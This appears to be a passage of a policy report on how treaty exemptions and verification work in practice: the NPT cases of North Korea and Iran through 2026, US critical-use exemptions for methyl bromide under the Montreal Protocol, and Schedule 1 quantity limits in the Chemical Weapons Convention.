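The board also changed when states must report the design of a new nuclear facility. The original Code 3.1 normally required states to submit the design no later than 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The modified version requires them to send the first design information as soon as they decide to build.

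The largest reform was the Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including its uranium mines, its fuel research and its manufacture of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors may visit more locations at 24 hours' notice, and sometimes at two hours' notice. The agency can then draw a conclusion about the whole country, not just the declared material. More than 140 states have a protocol in force, but the treaty does not require one, so a state with something to hide can decline it.

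### North Korea's reactor

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 and started a small reactor at Yongbyon the following year. It described the reactor as an experimental power plant, although the design was also well suited to producing plutonium. North Korea's safeguards agreement came into force only in April 1992. The country then declared that it had separated plutonium once, extracting about 90 grams from damaged fuel.

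Samples taken by the agency's inspectors did not fit that account. They indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, and the plutonium it presented did not match the waste. The agency could not tell whether grams or kilograms were missing. When it asked for a special inspection of two suspected waste sites, North Korea insisted its declaration was correct and said the sites were military and outside the agency's authority. In March 1993 North Korea gave notice that it would leave the treaty, citing American military exercises and accusing the agency of partiality. It suspended the notice in June, one day before it took effect.

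In 1994 North Korea unloaded the reactor's fuel in a way that kept inspectors from reconstructing how the reactor had been used earlier. War seemed possible that summer. In October the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze the reactor, its reprocessing plant and two larger reactors under construction. In return it would receive fuel oil and two power reactors of a type less suited to making plutonium. Inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years, and it held at those sites.

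The deal collapsed in late 2002. The United States accused North Korea of a secret enrichment programme, and its partners stopped the oil shipments. North Korea complained that the promised reactors were years late and that the United States was threatening it. It expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the treaty and that its nuclear work would "at this stage" serve only peaceful purposes such as electricity. In October 2006 it tested a nuclear device.

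Article X permits withdrawal if "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have endangered a state's supreme interests. The state must explain these events and give three months' notice to the other parties and the Security Council. North Korea gave one day's notice, arguing that it had already served the rest of the notice period in 1993. The parties have never agreed whether that was valid. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) gives the number of parties as 191, which still includes North Korea.

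North Korea used its civil nuclear program as cover for the undeclared plutonium, and inspectors discovered this within months. The spent fuel from 1994 is more troubling for the treaty, because North Korea had declared it and inspectors had monitored it for eight years. Once the inspectors left, North Korea could extract the plutonium from that fuel openly.

### Iran's undeclared work and the limits of 2015

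In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Iran replied that it was not yet required to declare Natanz, which was a defensible argument under the old Code 3.1 because no nuclear material had arrived there. But inspectors then found that over about 18 years Iran had imported uranium, converted it and tested centrifuges with it, all without reporting it. Iran said it had worked in secret because American pressure kept foreign companies from selling it civil technology.

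The agency's board found Iran in non-compliance in 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in 2006. The council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment and later imposed sanctions. Iran called the order unlawful and continued enriching uranium.

The agency also investigated evidence that Iran had studied how to make a bomb. In December 2015 it concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003, and that some activities had continued afterwards. It found that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies, and saw no credible sign of such work after 2009. Iran denied ever having had a weapons programme and dismissed much of the evidence as forged.

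By then Iran had reached the 2015 deal with the United States and five other powers. For 15 years, it could enrich uranium only to 3.67 per cent and keep no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process. That amount contains about 203 kg of uranium, including 7.4 kg of uranium-235, a tenth of a significant quantity for low-enriched material. The limits were meant to ensure that Iran would need about a year to produce enough material for one weapon. Checking compliance with them and with Iran's Additional Protocol cost an estimated €10.4 million a year, according to the IAEA (2025).

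To check compliance with the 2015 nuclear deal, inspectors needed only to weigh Iran's uranium stock and count its centrifuges. The two sides did not have to settle whether Iran had a right to enrich or what it wanted the uranium for. Inspectors reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. From 2019 Iran exceeded the limits step by step, arguing that the deal allowed it to respond to another party's breach. In April 2021, after sabotage at Natanz, it began enriching to 60 per cent and said it needed the material for medical isotopes.

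This explanation would be hard to defend under a proportionality test. The Bushehr power station runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) adds that Tehran's research reactor uses 20 per cent fuel and that the isotope plant is not processing any uranium targets. Iran is the only state without nuclear weapons to have produced and accumulated uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Producers elsewhere have made medical isotopes from highly enriched uranium, but that use hardly accounts for a stockpile of hundreds of kilograms. The treaty sets no limit on enrichment levels.

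### How many significant quantities Iran held

The agency could last estimate Iran's stock for 13 June 2025, when Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites. Of the 440.9 kg of uranium at up to 60 per cent, the IAEA had verified 432.9 kg and estimated the rest from operating records. The calculation for the verified part is short:

432.9 kg × 0.60 = 259.7 kg of uranium-235

259.7 kg ÷ 25 kg = 10.4 significant quantities

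Adding the estimated remainder brings the total to 10.6. The table repeats the calculation for all the uranium Iran held as hexafluoride. The figures are upper bounds because each category includes uranium "up to" the stated level. The 20 per cent row uses the 25 kg unit because uranium counts as highly enriched from that level.

| Enrichment | Uranium (kg) | Uranium-235, at most (kg) | Significant quantities, at most |
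|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 60% | 440.9 | 264.5 | 10.6 |
| Up to 20% | 184.1 | 36.8 | 1.5 |
| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 | 301.2 | 4.0 |
| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 | 47.8 | 0.6 |

The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, has said that Iran had the potential to make as many as ten bombs, but stressed that this does not mean it has one. A significant quantity is a unit used in accounting for nuclear material. To make a bomb, Iran would first have had to enrich the uranium further, losing some of it in the process, and then build a working device.

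The 5 per cent uranium contained more uranium-235 than the 60 per cent uranium, but the agency counts it as fewer significant quantities because it needs more enrichment. The remaining enrichment is less work than the percentages make it appear. In natural uranium, about 7 atoms in 1,000 are uranium-235. If none of these are lost, enrichment to 4.5 per cent removes about 844 of the other atoms, and enrichment to 90 per cent removes about 992. A plant making ordinary power-station fuel has therefore removed 85 per cent of the atoms that must be removed to reach 90 per cent, and at 60 per cent enrichment it has removed more than 99 per cent of them.

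### The strikes and the loss of inspection

On 31 May 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported on four places where Iran had failed to declare nuclear work or material. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* describes the findings as clear evidence of safeguards violations, mostly in the past, but no evidence of a current illicit programme. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance for the first time in nearly two decades. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites.

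The United States justified its attack as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. Iran rejected this in a legal note, reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Iran argued that self-defence requires an armed attack, that none had occurred, and that the Security Council had unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi reactor. It also asked what use safeguards are if states may replace inspection with force. No court has ruled on the attack.

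The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on a way to resume inspections. Inspectors then visited several undamaged sites, including the Tehran research reactor, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. Later that month Britain, France and Germany restored the UN sanctions that the 2015 deal had lifted. Iran, Russia and China do not accept that the old resolutions are in force again. If they are, they prohibit Iran from enriching uranium, however Article IV is interpreted. Iran ended the Cairo agreement in November, after the agency's board passed another critical resolution.

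The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Since then, IAEA inspectors have visited only Bushehr, most recently on 12 to 15 September. That month the IAEA board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

In his report of 13 November 2026, Grossi wrote that the IAEA could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material. Inspectors should normally check highly enriched uranium every month, but they have not seen Iran's for well over a year. The Business Times reported in *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* that they also cannot locate 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium. The agency does not know the exact location of a declared enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors had planned to visit for the first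 time on the day the bombing started.

### Iran's legal case

On 9 September 2026, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, argued that Iran had "neither stopped nor suspended" its obligations but could not perform them under attack and threat of attack (Najafi, 2026, *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*). He cited Article 61 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which lets a state suspend a duty that has become temporarily impossible to perform, and Article 62, which covers a fundamental change of circumstances. He added that the IAEA had withdrawn its own inspectors because it was unsafe to stay.

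Najafi also disputed the finding of non-compliance. He argued that the agency's statute requires credible and verifiable evidence of a breach, and that the agency had never reported the diversion of "even one gram". He said the board had closed the questions about Iran's past in December 2015 and was now relying on Security Council resolutions that had ended.

Iran's argument that compliance is impossible is fairly good for a collapsed tunnel or a site that may be bombed again, but weaker for its other duties. The IAEA lists 13 declared facilities that the 2025 attacks did not damage, and inspectors have worked safely at Bushehr. Iran also owes the agency a written report on the state of its nuclear material, which would not require anyone to enter a damaged building. Its claim that it has not suspended anything is hard to reconcile with the law of July 2025. International courts have also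 made it very hard for a state to be excused from its duties because circumstances have changed.

Iran has a more practical reason to withhold the report, because disclosing where it keeps its uranium would help an enemy choose targets. According to *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*, the Iranian news agency ABNA's account of the November board meeting, Tehran fears that the United States can see what inspectors learn and would use it to plan strikes. An American offer of up to $20 million for information about the programme has not eased this fear. The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied at the meeting that no technical obstacle prevented access and that inspectors were ready to return.

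Najafi's point about diversion depends on who carries the burden of proof, as did the dissents in the whaling case. Under Iran's safeguards agreement, the board can act when the agency cannot verify that no diversion has occurred, so the agency does not have to prove diversion. Requiring proof would reward a state for keeping inspectors out, but under the existing rule a state can fall under suspicion after someone else's bombing has destroyed the evidence.

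### Lawful until the last step

A government that wanted a bomb could do most of the work while still a member of the treaty. It could build power stations, learn to enrich uranium for them, enrich some of it to 20 per cent for a research reactor, and accumulate a stock, all under inspection. It could also do some of the research that a weapon needs, because that research has civil uses. Until it made a component that was useful only in a weapon, a critic would have trouble identifying a breach. It could then give three months' notice under Article X and build the weapon as a non-member.

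Iran fits this sketch imperfectly, because it concealed nuclear work and the Security Council ordered it to stop enriching. But most of its uranium enriched to 60 per cent came from declared plants that inspectors visited almost daily. Iranian politicians are now openly discussing withdrawal. Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) reported a bill in September, and two months later the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that parliament was ready to pass one quickly if the leadership decided to leave. In 2009 the Security Council affirmed that a state remains responsible for breaches it committed before withdrawing, but this does not help against a state that committed none.

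A lower limit on material would not distinguish dangerous states from others either. Japan held about 8.6 tonnes of separated plutonium on its own territory at the end of 2023, which is more than 1,000 significant quantities and about a hundred times what Iran's 60 per cent uranium represented. Japan says it will use the plutonium as reactor fuel and has promised to reduce the stock. Few governments accuse it of planning a bomb, because it has an Additional Protocol, a long record of open inspection, power stations that can burn some of the plutonium, and an alliance that gives it less need for a weapon. Most of these reasons concern Japan's conduct and situation, and inspectors can measure only some of them.

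Limits like those in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal can lengthen the warning time, but only while the state accepts them. Another approach is to make national enrichment plants unnecessary. Since 2019 the International Atomic Energy Agency has kept a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for countries whose supply fails. A state that buys its fuel and returns the spent fuel acquires much less latent weapons capacity than one that enriches uranium, but governments with their own plants have shown little interest in giving them up.

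### The states that did not build weapons

About 30 countries have nuclear power stations, and most of them have no nuclear weapons. NTI observes that the number of nuclear-armed states never reached the 30 or 40 that people once feared. There are nine, and four of them (India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea) are outside the treaty or say they have left it. North Korea is the only one that joined the treaty, used a civil programme to obtain the material for a weapon, and then tested one.

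The treaty is only one reason most countries have no nuclear weapons. American security guarantees gave Germany, Japan and South Korea a strong reason not to build them, and many other countries never wanted them. Still, the treaty's inspections made it easier for neighbours to trust one another, and states could join without giving up nuclear electricity.

In 2004 South Korea disclosed that its scientists had enriched uranium without declaring it. The agency's board expressed serious concern but did not find South Korea in non-compliance or report it to the Security Council. South Korea had volunteered the information, cooperated with inspectors and produced only milligrams of enriched material. Iran has complained of double standards, and the complaint has some force because the board has never set out how serious a failure must be to count as non-compliance.

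### The 2026 Review Conference

The treaty's members meet every five years to review it, and an agreed text could help to interpret Article IV. The conference that ended in New York on 22 May 2026 produced no such text, and neither did those in 2015 and 2022. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the final draft to the members because he saw no consensus.

A dispute about Iran stopped the 2026 NPT Review Conference from reaching agreement. The first draft described Iran's non-compliance and the attacks on its facilities at length. By the last draft, negotiators had cut this to one disputed paragraph, which declared that Iran could never "seek, develop or acquire" nuclear weapons. Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball (*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026) that the United States insisted on keeping language critical of Iran. Iran rejected this language and objected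 that the draft no longer condemned the strikes on its safeguarded sites. The American delegate told the conference that Iran had enriched uranium to levels "with no civilian purpose".

A paragraph on North Korea was also cut from the draft, apparently after Russian objections. According to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), another dispute might have prevented agreement on the text even without Iran. When the president proposed adopting only the procedural part, on improving future reviews, Russia, China and Iran also blocked that.

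Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that review conferences should not focus on regional issues, though they cannot ignore them. Focusing less on these issues might make agreement easier, but one of them, Iran, is also the main current test of what Article IV permits and what safeguards require. The treaty's obligations remain in force without a final document, and members will next review them in 2031.

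## Critical-use exemptions for methyl bromide under the Montreal Protocol

Under the Montreal Protocol, developed countries that wanted new supplies of the fumigant methyl bromide for their farmers after 2004 first needed the other members' consent, usually every year. By contrast, states rely on Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty while members still disagree about what the article permits. The United States obtained large methyl bromide exemptions in the first years, and critics said it had escaped the deadline. By 2013 its exemption had shrunk by 94 per cent.

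### Why the parties phased it out

Methyl bromide is a colourless, odourless gas that kills insects, weeds, fungi, roundworms and rodents. Growers inject it about 60 centimetres into the soil before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes, then cover the ground with plastic sheets. According to *Methyl Bromide*, a guide by the US Environmental Protection Agency, 50 to 95 per cent of the gas still reaches the atmosphere. There it releases bromine, which destroys ozone. A thinner ozone layer lets through more of the ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and cataracts.

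In 1997 the parties agreed that developed countries would end production and consumption of methyl bromide by 2005, with a later deadline for developing countries. The EPA's *2010 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide* sets out the US phaseout schedule: a freeze at the 1991 level of about 25,500 tonnes, then cuts of 25 per cent from 1999, 50 per cent from 2001 and 70 per cent from 2003.

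The protocol defines "consumption" as production plus imports minus exports. Methyl bromide that a company made before the deadline and stored did not count as consumption when a farmer used it later. The ban on new supplies therefore left old stocks available.

The protocol allows production after the deadline for "uses agreed by [the parties] to be critical uses", but it does not define a critical use.

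### The conditions of Decision IX/6

The parties set the conditions at the same 1997 meeting. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/6*, published by the protocol's administrative office, a use is critical only if the government requesting the exemption determines that:

- losing methyl bromide for that use would cause a significant market disruption; and
- the user has no technically and economically feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment and suits the crop and the circumstances.

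The second condition depends on the individual user. A grower can still qualify if a substitute works in sandy Florida soil but not in the grower's own soil, or if it would cost too much. The parties later acknowledged, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision Ex.II/1*, that most uses had feasible alternatives, but not always in the circumstances of a particular request. They also called the exemptions "limited, temporary derogations" from the phase-out.

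Even for a critical use, Decision IX/6 permits new production of methyl bromide only if users have taken all feasible steps to reduce use and emissions, existing stocks are insufficient, and an appropriate effort is under way to develop alternatives and get them approved. Developed countries must show that they have research programmes to develop alternatives.

Under the decision, outside experts on the protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) review requests against all these conditions except market disruption, and the decision doesn't define how large a disruption has to be. A country requesting an exemption could therefore largely judge for itself whether it met that condition.

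The parties adopted a simpler rule for emergencies. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/7*, a government can use up to 20 tonnes of methyl bromide after notifying the secretariat, and the panel evaluates the use afterwards. The parties could accept this later review because the quantity is so small.

### From the grower to the treaty meeting and back

In the United States, a request goes through five steps:

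1. Growers apply to the EPA, which sets a yearly deadline.
2. EPA biologists and economists review the applications, and the government combines those it accepts into a national nomination.
3. The Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee, a group of specialists under TEAP, examines the nomination and recommends an amount.
4. The parties decide at their annual meeting which uses and how much new production to allow.
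5. The EPA proposes a national rule, takes public comments and issues the final version.

One round of exemptions can take three years. For 2005, the EPA invited applications in May 2002 and issued its rule on 23 December 2004, nine days before the phase-out. Governments therefore had to forecast how quickly growers would adopt substitutes. For 2010, the United States asked in January 2008 for 15.7 per cent of its baseline, but a later EPA page, *Critical Use Exemption Information*, gives the request as 13.4 per cent, apparently because the government lowered it during the review.

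If the parties cannot agree on an exemption, the ban applies. Delay therefore favoured a grower's opponents, which gave growers who needed methyl bromide a strong reason to supply good evidence. Under the whaling convention, a government could still issue its permit when members of the Scientific Committee disagreed.

### The extraordinary meeting of 2004

In the first round of exemption requests, in February 2003, the United States asked for about 10,000 tonnes for 16 uses, according to the federal appeals court ruling in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (D.C. Circuit, 2006). The parties deadlocked over the proposed exemptions that November and called an extraordinary meeting for March 2004.

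The parties to the Protocol approved 8,942 tonnes of methyl bromide for American critical uses in 2005. Up to 7,659 tonnes could come from new production and imports, and the other 1,283 tonnes had to come from stocks.

The limit on new supplies equals 30 per cent of the 1991 baseline, the same as the American limit in 2003 and 2004. In its first year, the ban therefore did not reduce how much methyl bromide the United States could make or import, though it did restrict which users could receive the new gas.

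### The American figures

The EPA publishes the yearly amounts as percentages of the baseline. The tonnages below apply those percentages to 25,500 tonnes and are rounded.

| Year | Nominated | Authorised | Nominated (tonnes) | Authorised (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 39% | 37% | 9,950 | 9,440 |
| 2006 | 35% | 32% | 8,930 | 8,160 |
| 2007 | 29% | 26% | 7,400 | 6,630 |
| 2008 | 23% | 21% | 5,870 | 5,360 |
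| 2009 | 19.5% | 16.7% | 4,970 | 4,260 |
| 2010 | 13.4% | 12.7% | 3,420 | 3,240 |
| 2011 | 9.4% | 8.1% | 2,400 | 2,070 |
| 2012 | 4.6% | 4.0% | 1,170 | 1,020 |
| 2013 | 2.5% | 2.2% | 640 | 560 |

The 2005 figure is somewhat higher than the 8,942 tonnes approved in March 2004, presumably because the parties approved more later. The authorised amounts include gas from stocks, so they measure permitted use rather than new production.

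For 2014 the United States asked for 1.7 per cent, or about 430 tonnes, and it later stopped applying. By then the EPA had removed several uses from its list, including ginger, tobacco, cocoa beans, pistachios, and golf courses and turf, according to the EPA's *List of Critical Uses*.

Canada was the last country to hold an exemption. For strawberry runners, the young plants from which growers start new crops, it received 3.857 tonnes for 2024 (Ozone Secretariat, *Decision XXXV/15*) and 2.85 tonnes for 2025 (Ozone Secretariat, *Decision XXXVI/8*). Canada promised not to apply for 2026. In June 2025 its pesticide regulator cancelled the use of methyl bromide on soil before planting (Farms.com, *Do you use Methyl bromide and its associated end-use products?*, 2025).

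*Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2026) confirms that no country submitted a nomination in 2026. It says the last one arrived in 2025, but 2025 may be the year the exemption covered. The Ozone Secretariat (2024) had already described a nomination under review that year as apparently the last.

### The dispute over existing stocks

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, challenged the EPA's rule for 2005 in court. The rule allowed the full 7,659 tonnes of new supplies, although American companies already held a large stockpile. The EPA would not disclose the stockpile's size, but the D.C. Circuit noted that the record suggested it was at least as large as the whole American critical-use allocation for 2005.

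If that is right, stocks could in principle have covered every critical use that year. NRDC argued that the EPA should have subtracted all available stocks from new production and reserved them for critical users. The rule instead let other users buy from the stocks, so farmers who did not qualify for an exemption could still fumigate with stockpiled methyl bromide while manufacturers produced more for those who did.

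The EPA replied that it had stayed within the amounts the parties approved, and that their decisions did not require the United States to use up its stocks first. Under the March 2004 decision, governments only had to "take into account" available stocks. Decision IX/6 also mentions developing countries' need for methyl bromide, which is a reason to keep some stocks for export. But its condition on new production is fairly clear, and the EPA could hardly show that it had met the condition while keeping the size of the stockpile secret.

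The agency withheld figures for the American stockpile because its own regulations barred disclosure while a lawsuit over releasing the information was pending, and the court accepted this explanation. The other governments had still approved new production without those figures being public.

Later decisions dealt with stocks in more detail. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XVII/9*, covering 2006 and 2007, required countries to cover any gap between their approved uses and their permitted production from stocks. The parties also adopted a standard accounting form on which countries seeking exemptions had to report their stocks. The parties then had a crude material balance that they could check against the next request.

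### The court ruling of August 2006

NRDC's case depended on whether the parties' decisions were law in the United States. The Clean Air Act lets the EPA grant critical-use exemptions only if they are consistent with the protocol, and the protocol lets the parties decide on exemptions. NRDC argued that the parties' conditions therefore bound the EPA.

On 29 August 2006, the D.C. Circuit rejected the argument that the parties' later decisions on exemptions were American law. It described the protocol's exemption clause as an "agreement to agree", which contained no conditions for those decisions to interpret. Treating the decisions as American law would also have raised a constitutional problem, because an international meeting would be making law without Congress or the Senate. The court gave the example of three governments meeting under a fuel-saving treaty and agreeing on a lower speed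 limit, which nobody would think had changed American traffic law.

The court saw the decisions as political commitments that governments enforce through negotiation. It noted that when the parties met again to approve exemptions for 2006, after the EPA's rule took effect, they neither started the protocol's non-compliance procedure against the United States nor asked it to change its interpretation.

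The ruling was a victory for the EPA and for the American producers and importers, who had joined the case on its side. The court held that the rule broke no domestic law even if it was inconsistent with the parties' decisions, so the ruling did not establish that the United States had complied with Decision IX/6. Since the EPA had stayed within the total the parties approved, the judges also did not have to consider what would happen if it exceeded that total. The same court rejected a challenge to the 2007 exemption in January 2008, according to ELR's case digest *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2008).

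After the ruling, an American environmental group could not use the parties' conditions to challenge an exemption in federal court. Other governments could still object, and the United States needed their consent again the following year. This gave them more leverage than the whaling commission had through its power to criticise a permit, but it depended on their willingness to press the United States over methyl bromide use on strawberries.

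### Loophole or safety valve

Critics can fairly say that the exemption undid the deadline for most of a decade. From 2005 to 2013 the parties authorised about 40,700 tonnes for the United States, which was about 91 per cent of what it requested and more than one and a half times its 1991 consumption. Some of the uses, such as treating golf courses, were also hard to call critical, because it is difficult to see how switching to another treatment would have caused serious market disruption.

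The delay probably harmed people's health. NRDC's expert estimated that the new production allowed for 2005 would cause more than 10 deaths, 2,000 non-fatal skin cancers and 700 cataracts. The EPA and industry disputed NRDC's right to sue, but their estimates of the risk were similar. The industry's expert put a person's lifetime risk of non-fatal skin cancer from the rule at about 1 in 200,000, and the EPA's expert put it at 1 in 129,000. In a country of about 300 million people, this implies roughly 1,500 to 2,300 cases.

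On the other reading, the exemption eased the phase-out enough to keep the United States, the largest user, in the treaty while its use fell. Growers had no single substitute that worked as broadly, and a sudden ban could have ruined some of them. After the 1997 agreement, Congress told the EPA to follow the protocol's schedule but not to impose a stricter one. Since Congress was already wary of going beyond the treaty, it might have rejected a deadline without exemptions.

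Nobody can know whether the United States would have left the protocol or ignored the deadline without the exemption. The fall in its requests is better evidence that the exemption worked as a safety valve. If growers had found a permanent way around the ban, their government would have had little reason to ask for less every year. The early amounts are harder to defend, because the need to help growers does not explain the request for so much new gas when there was a large stockpile. On the available evidence, the exemption was too generous at first but eventually did what the parties intended.

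### What made the exemption shrink

The exemptions expired each year, so users had to justify them again, and opponents did not have to win a vote to end them. A sunset clause in an AI moratorium could work similarly. Yearly expiry also took a lot of work, since the 2010 nomination alone had separate chapters for 15 crops or uses, several of them more than 50 pages long.

Outside review had a small direct effect. Over the nine years in the table, the parties cut the American requests by about 9 per cent in total. The cuts grew from 5 per cent for 2005 to 14 per cent for 2009, but most of the decline in American exemptions came from the United States asking for less. The prospect of review may also have discouraged inflated requests, which these figures would not show. The parties did not always welcome the experts' advice. As late as 2024, their decision on Canada's exemption included a reminder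 that all parties "should strive to respect the results" of the committee's work.

Without the duty to research alternatives, a government could have kept passing the feasibility test, and so kept its exemption indefinitely, by never looking for a substitute. The parties also followed up with individual countries. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXVI/6*, which covers 2015 and 2016, they had asked Australia to submit the available results of its research by a set meeting. Japan faced no such binding duty over its lethal whaling research.

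Published figures showed whether a country's exemption requests were falling. Countries with exemptions also had to submit national management strategies and yearly accounts. Governments that had already given up methyl bromide could use this information to press those that had not.

The effects of these rules are hard to separate because they all applied at once. The EPA attributed the falling requests to new alternatives and "other factors". The alternatives might have arrived anyway, but the shrinking supply of methyl bromide gave companies a good reason to develop and sell them. The parties also had an easier task than the drafters of some other treaties, because growers wanted healthy crops and most had no reason to prefer methyl bromide once an alternative worked equally well.

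### The quarantine exemption, which has no cap

The protocol also exempts methyl bromide used for quarantine and pre-shipment, with almost none of these controls. Quarantine treatments stop specific pests from entering a country or region, and pre-shipment treatments are applied shortly before export to meet official requirements. Countries leave these amounts out of their controlled totals and do not need the parties' approval each year. The exemption has no expiry date. In 1999 the parties agreed to require reporting on these uses, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

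In 2024 countries reported producing 8,935 tonnes of methyl bromide for quarantine and pre-shipment, up from 8,026 tonnes the year before, and consuming about 8,000 tonnes. The United States and India account for almost half of that consumption. The total consumed is nearly as much as the American critical-use exemption for 2005 and about 2,800 times Canada's last one. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) reports that the atmospheric concentration of methyl bromide has stopped falling and thinks it is unlikely to fall much further unless emissions from quarantine, pre-shipment or unidentified sources decline.

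There are good reasons to treat quarantine differently. Exporters often cannot choose another treatment, because the importing country may insist on methyl bromide, as India does for logs from Uruguay. An invasive pest can also do permanent damage. TEAP expects that many countries will need methyl bromide against some quarantine pests for a long time. It sees much less need for pre-shipment use, because several alternatives are at least as effective, and suggests that the parties consider limiting that part of the exemption.

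The lack of a cap also gave countries a reason to classify uses as quarantine. The United States is the only country that counts some soil fumigation for nursery plants as quarantine or pre-shipment use. Other countries treated it as a controlled use and phased it out through the critical-use process. The American classification has some logic, since young plants can carry soil pests to new areas, but it moved a substantial amount of methyl bromide out of the shrinking critical-use exemption. In 2009 TEAP reported that this fumigation used up to 1,476 tonnes, about a third of the American critical-use authorisation that year. The amount has apparently fallen since, though the technical committee has no accurate figures. No treaty body has found the classification to be a violation.

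Some countries have reduced their quarantine use without a treaty limit. New Zealand's fell from 857 tonnes in 2021 to 26 tonnes in 2024, after tighter domestic limits on emissions made methyl bromide fumigation much more expensive. Exporters switched to another fumigant, phosphine, for logs in ships' holds, removed bark from other logs, and began capturing methyl bromide after use. Part of the use moved to India, where some logs are now treated with methyl bromide on arrival.

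Reported quarantine figures may also miss some use. Surveys have found methyl bromide used in sectors where no exemption applies, and researchers have estimated unexplained emissions in China of roughly 4,000 to 9,000 tonnes a year. The source of these emissions is unknown, so they do not prove that anyone has misused the quarantine exemption. But the parties have no yearly applications for quarantine use to compare them with.

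Supply may soon limit the use of methyl bromide even without a cap. The only American producer has said it will stop making the chemical at the end of 2026. India and the United States together have recently made more than three-quarters of the world's supply for quarantine and pre-shipment, so users will have to find other suppliers or use less.

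## Numerical limits in the chemical weapons and narcotics treaties

Montreal Protocol members had to agree on new figures for methyl bromide almost every year. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 sets fixed limits in its text, including one tonne per state of the most dangerous chemicals for permitted purposes. Under the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961, each government estimates how much morphine and other controlled drugs its patients will need in the coming year, and an independent board can set a different figure. Both treaties limit the amount of the substance itself, so an excess is detectable even if nobody knows what the holder intended. But one tonne is far more than a poisoner needs, and patients in many countries get much less morphine than they need.

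### Four permitted purposes

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) administers the chemical treaty. The treaty's general-purpose criterion exempts toxic chemicals held for "purposes not prohibited". Article II, as printed in the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, lists four groups of these purposes:

- industrial, agricultural, research, medical, pharmaceutical or other peaceful purposes;
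- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons;
- military purposes that do not use a chemical's toxicity as a method of warfare, such as fuelling vehicles;
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

The Biological Weapons Convention has a similar criterion but no figures. The chemical treaty adds three lists of chemicals, called schedules, each with its own rules.

Schedule 1 includes sarin, mustard gas and other chemicals that states have made as weapons, as well as closely related chemicals. The UK government (2016) describes these chemicals as having little or no use for permitted purposes. That made a low ceiling possible, because it would barely affect industry. Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals with more commercial uses, and the treaty sets reporting thresholds for them instead of ceilings. BZ, for example, is an incapacitating agent that armies once stockpiled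 and that drug companies also use. A site that handles more than 1 kg of it a year must declare it.

### The limits on Schedule 1

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows Schedule 1 chemicals for only some of the purposes in the four groups: research, medicine, pharmaceuticals and protection. Police forces and ordinary manufacturers may not use them. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives the quantity limits.

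| Where | Permitted purposes | Limit | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole country | All four | 1 tonne held at any time, and 1 tonne acquired in any year | Yearly declarations |
| One "single small-scale facility" | All four | The national tonne, with caps on the size of the equipment | Declaration and inspection |
| One other site | Protection only | 10 kg a year | Declaration and inspection |
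| Any number of other sites | Research, medicine, pharmaceuticals | More than 100 g and up to 10 kg a year each | Declaration and inspection |
| Any number of laboratories | Research, medicine, pharmaceuticals | Less than 100 g a year each | None routinely |

The limit on holdings keeps a state from building up a wartime stockpile and calling it research material. The limit on yearly acquisition keeps it from running a much larger plant and using up the output before it accumulates. Anything a state withdraws from its old weapons stocks also counts towards the yearly limit of one tonne, so it could not save an arsenal by relabelling the weapons as research material.

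The one-tonne ceiling is probably far more than anyone needs for testing gas masks, but the types and quantities of chemicals must also be "strictly limited to those which can be justified" for the purpose. A state that held 900 kg and could not justify it would still be in breach.

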